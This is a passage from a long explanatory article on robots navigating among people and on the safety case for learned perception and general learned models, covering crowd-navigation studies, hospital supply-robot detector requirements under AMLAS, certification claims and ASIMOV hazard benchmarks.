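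The trial has weaknesses. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved, and signs at the doors warned of a robot. The team attempted about 800 runs and collected data on 488. The robot was also slow, with the reactive planner limited to 0.3 metres per second.

The result is also less direct evidence for machine learning than for cooperation. Trautman's method combines a hand-written avoidance formula with individual forecasts learned from recorded tracks, and it uses no neural network. *Frozone* (2020) describes a planner that does not assume any cooperation. It calculates where the robot would be likely to freeze and steers the robot away from that zone. This reduces freezing in crowds of up to about one person per square metre, but according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely beyond a certain density without people's help.

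### Where hand-written rules break down

Programmers have tried to write cooperation as a fixed rule. One well-known example, reciprocal velocity obstacles, assigns each party a fixed share of the avoiding. It works well between robots running the same program. When Trautman and his co-workers tried it in the cafeteria, tracking errors made the robot behave erratically, and it failed to respond even to a single person walking straight at it. The rule also assumes that everyone chooses a speed and direction in a prescribed way, which people don't do. One person steps aside early, another is looking at a phone, and a third expects the robot to give way because she is carrying a tray. A programmer can add an exception for the tray, but there is no obvious end to the exceptions needed.

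The simplest rule for predicting movement is that people keep their present speed and direction. It works for about a second in a plain corridor but fails where people turn off, such as at a lift or a nurses' station. In the cafeteria, the team recorded how long people lingered in each part of the floor and grouped the results into likely destinations. From the same tracks, they estimated how often people went from one destination to another and how long the trip took. An engineer could have marked the pizza counter on a map by hand but could only have guessed at the probabilities.

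Newer systems use neural networks for more of this work. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a four-legged robot that uses a network to forecast 20 possible sets of movements over the next 2.4 seconds. The planner gives less weight to later positions, which are harder to predict. The network treats the robot as one of the walkers, so its forecasts can account for people reacting to the robot.

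Gestures are hard to define in advance. A rule might make the robot wait when someone's hand is above the elbow with the palm facing forward. That covers a nurse who signals clearly, but it would also stop the robot for a child waving to her grandmother, and it would miss a man who can't raise his arm. The same movement can mean "stop" or "hello" depending on where the person is looking and what has just happened. A trained model can use such context if its training examples include it. Even a hand-written gesture rule tends to depend on a learned component, because software usually uses a neural network to locate the hand and elbow in a camera image.

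Speech recognition has relied on trained models for decades because accents, background noise and individual voices change the sound of a word too much for anyone to describe it by formula. Once the robot has recognized the words, fixed rules can still interpret them. A list of commands such as "stop" and "go to ward four" is easy to test and may be enough for trained staff, but it fails with visitors, who don't know the list. A rule that looks for the word "stop" would also react the same way to "stop here", "don't stop here" and "does this lift stop at the third floor?" A language model can usually distinguish these, although nobody can list in advance the sentences it will misinterpret.

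In laser scanner data, a queue across the robot's path looks like a wall. A planner that treats it as one must go round or wait for the queue to disperse, which could take all morning in a hospital pharmacy. The polite solution is to approach slowly and let people make room. An engineer could write that behaviour as a rule, but the robot must first recognise that the people are queuing. The same approach would be wrong for relatives standing round a bed, who may be just as close together.

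The usual rule for distance sets a fixed personal space around each person, or penalizes paths that pass nearby. Researchers took these distances from studies of how close people stand to one another. Trautman points out that robots designed this way mostly dealt with sparse crowds and scripted encounters, and that the rules cover how to avoid people but not how to cooperate with them. In a crowd of one person per square metre, a robot that must keep 1.2 metres from everyone can't move at all. A fixed distance can also be too small. Fang and colleagues give the example of people posing for a photograph, where the widest gap, between the camera and the group, is the one place the robot should not go. They also mention a worker on a ladder, around whom a robot should take particular care.

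### How closely an ordinary planner matches human driving

These examples show that hand-written rules fail, but not how often. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, tried to measure how often they fail on the Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND). The dataset contains 8.7 hours of driving in 138 trajectories, covering 25 miles on and around a busy university campus in Austin, Texas. Four people took turns steering two robots, a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot, by remote control in a way they considered polite.

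The team replayed the sensor recordings to a planner and had it plan a path to the point that the human driver had reached ten metres further on. They measured the distance from each point on either path to the nearest point on the other, and took the largest of these distances. If it was small, they counted the plan as socially compliant.

They tested four classical geometric planners. The best was move_base, a standard program for research robots, with its default settings. Its path stayed within one metre of the driver's in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios. The other three, which made special provisions for people, such as a penalty for paths close to them, matched the drivers slightly less well. In roughly 5 per cent of scenarios, the geometric planners strayed more than three metres from the driver's path. The team examined 50 of these scenarios and found that many required reasoning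 that a geometric planner can't do, such as expecting a waiting line to open.

They then trained a neural network to copy the drivers, a method called behaviour cloning. On SCAND recordings left out of training, the network matched the drivers more closely than move_base did. But on new laboratory recordings of people crossing the robot's path, approaching it head-on or walking ahead of it, the network's agreement with the drivers fell sharply, while that of move_base stayed the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A hospital that bought such a robot would introduce a similar shift from the first day of use.

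The team's remedy was a hybrid planner that uses a classifier to predict whether move_base, the geometric planner, would depart from what a human driver would do. If the classifier predicts agreement, move_base drives. Otherwise, the behaviour-cloning network does. On both sets of recordings, the hybrid did about as well as the better of its two parts. For the real robots, the team added a strict rule that returns control to move_base for a set time whenever an obstacle comes within a set distance. The learned planner therefore chose how to behave towards people only while they were beyond that distance.

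Ten people took part in each of three situations with each robot. They encountered each planner five times and rated the encounters on questions such as whether the robot had obstructed them or kept a comfortable distance. Higher average ratings are better.

| Robot and situation | Geometric (move_base) | Learned | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, meeting head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | **4.04** |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | **4.06** |
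| Jackal, narrow doorway | **4.08** | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, meeting head-on | **3.73** | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | **3.48** |
| Spot, narrow doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | **3.82** |

The hybrid had the highest average in four of the six cases and lost narrowly to the geometric planner in the other two. On the Jackal, its only clear advantage over move_base came in the head-on meetings, because in the other two situations the classifier mostly left move_base in control. In many runs on that robot, the learned planner alone failed to reach the goal, or the experimenters had to step in to prevent a collision. The reported statistical test compares all three planners at once, so it doesn't show that people preferred the hybrid to move_base in any particular situation.

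The 80 per cent figure needs careful reading too. Each scene records only one driver's solution and, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that passes a visitor on the left when the driver went right may be just as polite. The measure also compares only the shapes of the paths, so a robot that follows the driver's line exactly but doesn't slow down for a child gets a perfect score. A one-metre difference between paths can be trivial in an open square but cause a collision in a corridor. People in a recording can't respond to the robot's planned path, so the measure leaves out the cooperation at issue in the frozen robot problem. High agreement may also be largely because most of the driving was easy.

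*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) uses imitation to make robots behave as people want, so it matters whose driving the robot imitates. Four drivers on a Texas campus may not be a good guide to what a frightened patient in a hospital corridor would prefer.

Raj and colleagues also used a weak learning method in this study, a simple form of behaviour cloning that they suggest replacing with something better. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the design of the network and its training can matter. With the same training data, its system had one sixth as many collisions per metre as plain behaviour cloning and three times the success rate. Both systems were learned, so the comparison doesn't show whether the better one would beat a geometric planner.

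### Vision-language models on real robots

Since 2025 much of the research has moved to vision-language models, which are trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. They are attractive because their training data already includes queues, ladders and people taking photographs, so nobody has to collect robot recordings of each. In the system built by Fang and colleagues, a conventional search finds three to six collision-free paths, the software draws them on the camera image, and the model picks the one that would disturb people least. A separate controller then keeps the robot clear of pedestrians. They report that in tests in four kinds of social situation, this robot spent less time inside people's personal space than any other system compared.

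*G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to score objects. A person in the way gets a score from 1 to 5 according to the danger, and someone walking in the robot's direction can get −1, which leads the robot to follow them. The software turns the scores into a map of penalties, and an ordinary optimisation method finds a path that keeps the penalties low. The team compared this system with five others in a crowded 150-metre campus corridor, and each system made six trips. A supervisor paused the robot when it was about to hit something or tried to enter an off-limits car park.

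| System | Pauses to prevent a collision | Pauses at the car park | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based obstacle avoidance (dynamic window) | 2 | 0 | 392 s |
| Rule-based repulsion from people (social force) | 3 | 13 | 352 s |
| Following people who lead the way | 6 | 7 | 322 s |
| One network from camera to path (CityWalker) | 15 | 9 | 403 s |
| Model chooses among paths (method of Fang and colleagues) | 10 | 11 | 518 s |
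| G2-Nav | 0 | 0 | 278 s |

G2-Nav needed no pauses and rule-based obstacle avoidance needed two, a difference that could be luck over only six trips. The difference in speed is more convincing, as G2-Nav took 29 per cent less time. Rule-based avoidance lost time by stopping abruptly and getting trapped in corners. CityWalker, which had learned from videos of people walking, generally planned sensible routes but overlooked small fixtures on the walls, including a protruding pipe. In this corridor, learning helped most when it influenced the choice of route and the laser scanner detected the obstacles.

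Liao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and it was probably unfair to Fang and colleagues' method. That method normally uses a smaller model trained for the task so that it answers quickly. Liao's team gave it a plain path-following controller and the same general model that their own system used. The general model took about four seconds per answer.

At the trial's speed limit of 1.0 metre per second, the robot travels four metres during the four-second delay, relying on an old image. Liao and colleagues therefore added a fast check with the laser scanner, which covers a strip 0.8 metres wide and as long as the distance the robot will travel in 1.5 seconds. If an unexpected object appears in the strip, the system penalises that path so heavily that the robot reacts at once. The check intervened ten times in the corridor, or about 20 times an hour. Unlike a supply robot's protective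 zone, it ignores objects that the learned detector has already registered, though these still appear on the obstacle map. The check is therefore not independent of the learned components. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) tackles the delay by using text descriptions only during training, so the finished network reacts to the camera image without composing an answer. In real-world tests it improved on the next best system by about 42 per cent.

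The G2-Nav team also replayed SCAND recordings and found that the system's planned paths differed from the drivers' by 0.55 metres on average. With the fast safety check switched off, the distance fell to 0.48 metres, although the error in direction rose slightly, from 15.6 to 15.9 degrees. By distance alone, the system did better without the check, because the drivers had known what was happening around them and had seen no need for sudden avoidance. A planner that braked for a passing runner therefore departed further from their paths.

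## The case for learned perception inside safety functions

A supply robot that collects linen may have to drive underneath a trolley to lift it. The trolley's legs then stand inside the protective zone, so the designer has to shrink the zone to almost nothing for the last metre. Over that metre, the scanner does not protect a child crouching behind the trolley. A detector that could distinguish the child from the trolley could let the robot approach the trolley but stop it if a child is there.

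People who would allow learned perception inside a safety function point to tasks where the robot should stop for a person but not for other objects. Software that recognises people is nearly always learned, so a designer who rules out learning must either leave the hazard in place or give up the task.

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a factory where people and driverless vehicles share the floor around a robot arm. The arm should stop for a person but keep working when a vehicle passes, because the team does not consider a collision between the two machines a safety hazard. A light barrier would stop the arm for both. The team works at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that helps draft ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI and functional safety. The institute's *PROTECT* describes a prototype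 camera system that distinguishes people from other objects and is meant to surpass light barriers.

Not every case where a flat scanner fails calls for learned perception. Someone lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam, but a three-dimensional distance sensor might detect them without recognising them as a person. Learning is hardest to avoid when the robot must treat a person differently from an object of the same size in the same place.

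These engineers do not ask for lower standards. *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, sets developers the goal of a learned implementation that meets its defined safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues, also at York, have developed a six-stage method for showing this, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in which each stage adds a part to the assurance case. They illustrate it with a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car, but the stages work equally well for a camera-based detector that must find people in a hospital corridor, including someone who has collapsed.

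### Turning "do not hit people" into numbers

In the first stage of AMLAS, which sets the scope, developers claim that the detector meets its share of the robot's safety requirements in a stated environment. This differs from a claim about performance, because a detector that finds 99 per cent of people may be safe on a slow robot with a soft bumper but dangerous on a fast one.

Developers cannot test a detector against "do not hit people", so they have to turn it into requirements they can test. Paterson and colleagues derive three for the stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of images once the car is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and keep false detections to fewer than 1 per cent of images.

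With a scanner that reacts in 0.2 seconds, the supply robot needs a separation distance of 1.77 metres to stop for someone walking towards it. Suppose that the camera takes ten images a second and the robot stops as soon as the detector reports a person in any one of them. Giving the detector five chances to find the person adds half a second to the reaction time. The robot and the person approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so the separation distance grows by 1.3 metres, to 3.07 metres.

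The developers also need to know how many missed people are tolerable. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. This gives a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and dividing it by the number of signs along those miles gives the permissible chance of missing each sign. In the hospital, the benchmark might be a careful porter. Suppose the safety engineers allow one missed person per 100,000 hours, and the robot meets 20 people an hour whom it would hit if it did not stop. The detector may then miss at most one in 2 million of these people.

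| Property | Requirement on the supply robot's detector |
|---|---|
| Range | Report anyone in the robot's path at least once in five successive images, starting at 3.07 m |
| Missed people | At most one encounter in 2 million without a report in those five images |
| Position | Place a person no more than 0.1 m farther away than she is |
| False alarms | At most one an hour, or one false report in 36,000 images |
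| Body sizes and postures | Meet the limit on missed people separately for small children and for adults standing, sitting, crouching and lying down |
| Mobility aids | Meet the same limit separately for people with wheelchairs, walking frames, crutches and drip stands |

The requirement has to count whole encounters instead of images, because misses in successive images tend to go together. If misses were independent, the stop-sign figure of 95 per cent per image would be good enough, since a detector that missed a person in one image out of 20 would miss her five times running about once in 3.2 million encounters. But if one person in a thousand is in a posture that the detector always misses, it will miss one person in a thousand however many images it takes, which is 2,000 times the limit. The requirement also has to count encounters separately for each group, because if one person in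 500 is lying on the floor, a detector that misses all of them can still find 99.8 per cent of people overall.

Someone lying still does not walk towards the robot, so the robot can wait to brake until it is 0.65 metres from her. Between 3.07 and 0.65 metres, the camera takes about 24 images. The extra images help if a passing shadow caused the first miss, but probably not if the training data contained no people lying on the floor.

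The false-alarm limit is much stricter than the one for stop signs. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image, the detector would produce a false report every ten seconds on average. The designer could make the robot wait for a second report before stopping, but the robot would then miss more people.

All these figures depend on the hazard analysis. AMLAS assumes that the safety engineers have identified the right requirements. If they overlooked people lying on the floor, the developers could complete the other five stages without error and the robot could still drive into a patient who has fainted. The best protection is probably to involve people who know the building. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to software that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis patients. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define the unsafe treatments together,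 and they found the early stages a significant challenge.

### Requirements in the model's own terms

The developers next restate the requirements in terms of what the model receives and produces. A camera-based detector draws boxes on an image and does not measure distances in metres, so they replace a limit on position error with a minimum overlap between the detector's box and the true one. They claim that any model meeting the restated requirements would also meet the originals. To check this claim, experts can review the translation, or the developers can simulate a robot whose detector makes exactly the permitted errors and see whether the robot hits anyone.

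York's example shows how translating a requirement can weaken it. The example combines misses, false alarms and position errors into a single score, mean average precision, and sets a minimum of 0.90. Kurzidem and colleagues warn against such scores because a model can do well on them and still make systematic errors, so they prefer to count the misses. Their objection is convincing for the corridor, where a detector could score well on people who are standing and still miss those who are not. Paterson and colleagues do expect developers to show that the chosen minimum satisfies the original requirements, but they list defining precise measures as an open question.

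The model must also meet its requirements as conditions change. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues vary rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, and how much of the sign is hidden or damaged. In the corridor, the list of conditions might include night lighting, sunlight on a polished floor, and how much of a person a blanket or trolley hides. If the list omits a condition, the argument can fail even if the model passes every test.

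### Data that stand in for a definition

Nobody can write down exactly what a person looks like, so the training data have to serve as the definition. The developers claim that these data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

Relevant data resemble what the robot's own camera will record, so pictures from the ceiling would be a poor substitute for pictures from knee height. Complete data cover every realistic combination of conditions, and their number rises quickly. York's list for stop signs allows up to 1,728 combinations. For the corridor, five postures, four body sizes, six options for mobility aids, three kinds of lighting and three degrees of concealment would give 1,080, before the developers remove the impossible ones.

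Accurate data have correct labels. If the person labelling the images overlooks a patient under a blanket, a test will count it as correct when the detector misses the patient too. Training the labellers and checking a random sample of their labels reduces this risk. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class. They are difficult to collect because the cases that matter most for safety tend to be rare.

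In York's example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. A hospital could similarly use actors to represent people who have fallen, but if every actor lies on the same blue mat, the network may learn to recognise the mat. Kurzidem and colleagues describe a similar problem, where all the good examples come from bright daylight and all the bad ones from the night.

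### Training and independent testing

During training, the developers keep a log of their decisions and the reasons for them. The log supports a claim that they chose a suitable type of model and developed it properly. Training usually produces several models that pass the internal tests, and the developers pick one with a good balance between misses and false alarms.

An assessor can use the log to find weak reasoning. In York's example, the developers save effort by starting from a network already used in a driverless truck, arguing that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. The supply robot's developers might start from a detector for pedestrians in the street. Their argument would be weaker because pedestrians are nearly always upright, and the robot may encounter people who are not. Even if the log gives good reasons throughout, it is only indirect evidence that the detector finds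 people.

Direct evidence comes from verification, which has to be independent of development. Developers who try many models on the same test images tend to choose one that happens to suit those images. The verification team therefore uses images the developers have never seen and looks for realistic but difficult cases. Paterson and colleagues suggest fog combined with a partly hidden sign in low light. In the hospital, a difficult case might be a patient in dark pyjamas lying half behind a trolley at night.

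A difficult test set is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't show how often the detector will miss people in service, because the corridor has a different mix of easy and hard cases. To estimate that rate, the hospital would also need a sample of ordinary encounters, which would have to be very large for a limit of one miss in 2 million.

For some models, the team can add a mathematical proof. The tool DeepCert calculates how much fog could cover a test image before the model's answer might change. The proof holds for every level of fog below that limit, whereas a test can cover only a few levels. However, it applies only to images in the verification set, so a proof for an image of a standing nurse doesn't cover a patient on the floor. Such proofs also require too much computation for many of the large networks that industry uses.

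### Installation and later changes

A detector that passes its tests on the developers' computers may do worse on the robot, whose small processor may need a compressed network that stores its numbers less precisely. Under AMLAS, developers therefore repeat the verification tests on the robot's hardware. They also record their assumptions about the camera, the software and the surroundings so that later changes are noticed.

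The claim at this last stage covers the robot's whole working life, but ordinary events can make it false, such as the hospital buying darker blankets or turning an adult ward into a children's ward. AMLAS addresses this with monitoring, both of the detector's performance while it runs and of wider changes in how people use it. Paterson and colleagues give the example of software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, the team learned that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and its discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis.

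Failures to detect a person are particularly hard to monitor because the detector gives no signal when they happen. Another sensor or a member of staff has to notice the error, early enough to prevent contact if possible.

### A person detector measured against a safety limit

Kurzidem and colleagues tested a detector against such a limit. They mounted three cameras on the ceiling around a robot arm and ran the detection software on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people. The software missed 1,897 people, about 25 per cent. The researchers had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the miss rate in ordinary operation would probably be lower.

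They set the limit at PL b, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. A miss rate of 0.2518 raised to the ninth power is about 4 in a million, so they calculated that nine successive images would be enough if the misses were independent. Their own examples show that the misses are not independent. The software had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe, which takes much longer than capturing nine images, and with another carrying a box that hid most of his body.

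The calculation also compares a probability per group of images with a limit per hour. At ten images a second, someone who spends an hour near the arm appears in 4,000 groups of nine. Even if misses were independent, the software would miss a whole group about once every 61 hours, whereas the limit allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. On the same assumptions, the team would need groups of 15 to meet the limit, and the arm would take longer to react.

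Kurzidem and colleagues present this as one round in a repeated cycle of testing and improvement, not as a finished safety function. Their remedies include the additional camera views and a conventional motion detector, which uses no learning, as a backup when the network misses someone. The detector should notice a worker tying a shoe, since his hands are moving. It is less promising for the supply robot, because a patient who has fainted may lie still, and the whole corridor appears to move when viewed from a camera on a moving robot.

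### A learned monitor in a motor factory

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* reports that the robot maker Neuromeka tried a learned safety monitor in production. A two-armed robot soldered cables to electric motors for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, while workers came and went with materials. It finished 108 motors.

A laser sensor at the corner of the workstation measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Software divides the space into cubes with 5-centimetre sides and marks those that the robot and its tool fill. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which cubes contain something else, including cubes hidden from the sensor. If more than 0.1 per cent of the stop zone is occupied, the robot stops. If only the slow-down zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, exceeds that limit, the robot slows to 70 per cent of normal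 speed.

The whole monitored space contains about 28,000 cubes, so 0.1 per cent of it would be 28 cubes, or 3.5 litres, roughly the volume of an adult's arm. Each zone is smaller, so fewer cubes are enough to trigger a response. An assessor would still want to know whether a single hand always exceeds the threshold.

The team trained the monitor without any images of people. They did so mainly in simulation, where randomly moving boxes represented workers and other obstacles, and added less than eight minutes of real recordings with nobody present to teach it to ignore cables and tubes. Because the monitor estimates only whether space is occupied, unusual clothing and postures should matter less than they do for a person detector. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that some hazards depend on recognising a person. It shows that learning is also useful for distinguishing the robot's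 own cables and tubes from everything else.

The team compared the cost of different rules by replaying recordings from the production of ten motors.

| Rule | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Fixed: stop for anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |
| Learned monitor with the zones used in the factory | 9% |
| Learned monitor with a stop zone that grows with the robot's speed | 11% |

The savings may not all come from learning. The fixed rule stopped the robot when someone was just beyond the table's edge, where the factory version of the learned monitor only slowed it. A fixed rule with a slow-down zone would have been a fairer baseline. The comparison also measures lost time, which shows the monitor's value to the factory, but it doesn't count people who went undetected, so it doesn't show how safe the monitor is.

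At the reduced speed, the robot's calculated impact energy is at most 0.295 joules, which is below the limit of 0.49 joules for a hand but above the limit of 0.11 joules for a face. The robot works below head height, so a blow to the face is unlikely. However, the robot slows down only if the monitor detects someone. If the monitor misses a hand, the robot continues at full speed. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, it could then reach about 0.60 joules, which is above the limit for a hand. The only protection would then be the arm's built-in collision stop.

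Neuromeka's team describes the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and says certification would require more rigorous validation. Five hours of operation is far too short to reveal a failure that should occur less than once in 100,000 hours.

### Certified sensors that use learning

NeuraSafe, a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta, is the best candidate for a certified learned person detector. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the sensor is certified for functional safety at SIL 1 under EN 61508, and claims that it is the first camera sensor of its kind to achieve this. Safety integrity levels (SILs) range from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and SIL 1 corresponds roughly to PL b or c. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade paper, attributes the certification to TÜV, a name that several separate testing companies share. The sensor works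 as a virtual fence. According to Technický týdeník, the machine slows down or stops when a person leaves the safe area.

Invanta's announcement does not establish what the certifier assessed. It names no certifier and gives no rate of missed people, range of postures or clothing, or limits on lighting. A SIL 1 certificate could rest largely on the electronics, the self-tests and the company's software development process. By contrast, exida's certificate for the ultrasonic sensor specifies the exact safety function and the standards the assessors applied, including IEC 61496, which covers protective sensors. Invanta may well have a valid certificate, but its public claim does not confirm that an independent body has certified the network's ability to find people.

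Buyers need to read similar claims closely. LUIS Technology advertises "the first safe AI camera" for commercial vehicles and mobile machinery, and describes its framework as "safety ready". Its listed features include a safety microcontroller under the automotive standard ISO 26262 and contamination detection. These are useful, but they don't show how often the network misses people.

### Complete documents and low error rates

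The main objection to this approach is that a manufacturer could produce every document AMLAS calls for and still sell a detector that misses too many people. The same concern applies to certifying processes. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers the management processes of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng's research and development centre. Good processes make mistakes less likely, but the certificate doesn't include an error rate for any detector.

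Supporters can reply that AMLAS requires test results as well as documents. They can also argue, convincingly, that an error rate means little without the documents. Someone who saw only the 25 per cent error rate measured at Fraunhofer would not know that the team had chosen difficult images. A rate of 0.1 per cent measured on standing staff would make the system look more reliable than it is.

Supporters of learned perception can also point out that nobody calculates a failure rate for design errors in ordinary safety software, so it may seem unfair to demand one for a learned component. But an assessor can check a stopping rule line by line and can't check a neural network that way, so the safety argument for the network has to rely much more on test results.

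An independent team has applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, and a group that includes one of its developers has applied it to a wildfire alert system, so engineers can evidently use it. But Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works in practice. They also leave open how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective and how to keep the evidence valid as conditions change.

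When a detector can't meet its requirement, Kurzidem and colleagues recommend renegotiating the requirement or changing another part of the system. For the supply robot, the designer could limit the speed under the trolley so that the bumper stops the robot before it presses hard enough to injure anyone. A child the detector missed would then feel a nudge, and the hospital could tolerate far more misses than one in 2 million.

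## The case for robots controlled by general learned models

A robot that moves slowly and stops at the lightest touch can still scald a child by handing her a mug of hot coffee, even if it hits nothing and keeps every distance its designer specified. Supporters of general learned models argue that many dangers around a useful robot are like this, and that only software with broad knowledge of the world can recognise them. They expect such models to make robots safer as well as more capable. For example, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents Google's newest reasoning model for robots as its most capable and safest.

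### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns instructions and images into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists the inputs of one such model as text, camera images and numbers describing the robot's posture. The model outputs other numbers that move the robot. The developers started from a general model and trained it on images, text and recordings of robots at work. As the robot moves, the network receives new images and produces new movements.

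When a general learned model controls a robot, nobody has to program each task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that was asked in conversational language to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to the table, picked up the can and carried it to the shelves. Google DeepMind divides this work between two models. A reasoning model talks to people, plans the steps, checks progress and can call for a stop, while an action model produces the movements.

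### Dangers that a distance sensor cannot measure

Suppose the supply robot parks in front of a fire exit while it waits for a lift. Standing still is normally its safe state, but here it could trap people if a fire broke out. Further on, a cleaner has put out a wet-floor sign. The laser scanner detects the sign only as a small obstacle, so the robot steers around it and onto the wet floor, where its usual separation distance of 1.77 metres is too short. Software that recognised the sign as a wet-floor warning could slow the robot to just under 0.6 metres per second. At that speed, 1.77 metres would be enough even with the braking rate halved.

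Engineers can anticipate some of these dangers. They can mark the fire exits on the robot's map and forbid it to hand over hot drinks. But the map becomes wrong when builders close a corridor and tape up a paper sign pointing to another exit, and the rule about hot drinks doesn't cover hot soup.

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, distinguish hard constraints from context-dependent ones. Software can check a hard constraint, such as stopping when a person is within half a metre, directly from measurements. A context-dependent constraint, such as not handing over a tool blade first or pausing when the person seems distracted, involves something that no sensor measures directly. The paper describes hard constraints as trivial for ordinary software and context-dependent ones as the real reason to involve a language model in safety.

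Accident records give an idea of how long a complete list of rules would have to be. A US surveillance system collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals. One report describes a three-year-old who had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An engineer could write a rule about pill cases, but the next report would describe something else. A model trained on much of what people have written has probably encountered descriptions of most common dangers, but also prejudices that could affect how a robot treats people. Researchers have to test which dangers the model will recognise, because there is no list they can read.

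### A model that proposes rules and a controller that enforces them

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system for places where the robot has neither a map nor a list of local rules. A vision-language model receives the camera image and a general guideline, such as following pedestrian social norms. The model names the objects that matter for safety and combines each with one of four spatial terms: on, near, around or between. For example, it should mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, and also the gaps between traffic cones in a row.

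Another learned model then finds those objects in the image, and a depth camera locates the marked areas on a floor grid with 20-centimetre squares. The system counts how often it has observed each square as safe or unsafe, and treats the square as safe if at least half the observations say so. Finally, a controller that uses no learning limits how fast the robot may approach the nearest unsafe area:

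approach speed ≤ 0.25 × distance to the unsafe area

The robot may approach at 1.0 m/s from four metres away and at 0.25 m/s from one metre away, and it must stop at the boundary. The controller keeps the robot within that limit while changing its intended movement as little as possible. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a checker overrides an untrusted component.

The team tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In each place, two tasks were safe and two led the robot towards a contextual danger. The team ran each task five times. A run counted as a success if the robot completed a safe task or avoided the danger in an unsafe one.

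| Source of the robot's safety rules | Successes in safe tasks | Successes in unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules for the scene, supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| General rules that a language model wrote in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Obstacle avoidance scored zero because the team chose dangers that it cannot detect. The result shows that such dangers exist and that CORE can deal with some of them, but the test included only six different unsafe tasks and did not measure how common these dangers are in a real hospital. In the first row, the robot did slightly better with rules from someone who already knew the scene, so working out rules on the spot is most useful where nobody could have described the scene beforehand, as with a sign that a cleaner put out five minutes ago.

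On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. One failure came from an overcautious rule. In the other three, the system failed to detect an object correctly or misjudged where the danger was.

Speed is a further weakness. On 100 test images, the language model the team chose correctly identified 91 per cent of safe areas and 85 per cent of unsafe areas, but it took 4.1 seconds per answer. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but identified only 67 per cent of the unsafe areas. CORE failed twice in the unsafe simulated tasks, both times because the model recognised the danger too late.

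Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that 90 per cent of journeys will stay out of unsafe areas, provided their estimate of the model's detection rate is sound. A failure in one journey in ten may be acceptable if the robot crosses a patch of grass, but not if it hits a person. CORE is good evidence that a general model can recognise dangers that a scanner misses, but it offers little evidence that the model could replace the scanner. CORE also covers only dangers tied to a location on the floor, so it cannot express a rule against giving a child hot coffee.

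### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests assess judgement about physical hazards. On the first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), two leading models of the time scored about 90 per cent on questions based on hospital injury reports.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) made the tests harder and added images and video. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has 319 written scenes based on injury reports, 287 short generated videos and 164 generated images, each with a physical limit such as the heaviest object the robot can lift. Five people answered the questions about each written scene and video, and the researchers removed cases where the five disagreed too much.

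| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury in a written scene from four options | 92.3% correct (average of three large models) |
| Judge whether the possible injury is severe | 88.7% correct (same average) |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct (top score) |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct (top score) |
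| Point only to objects that respect the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

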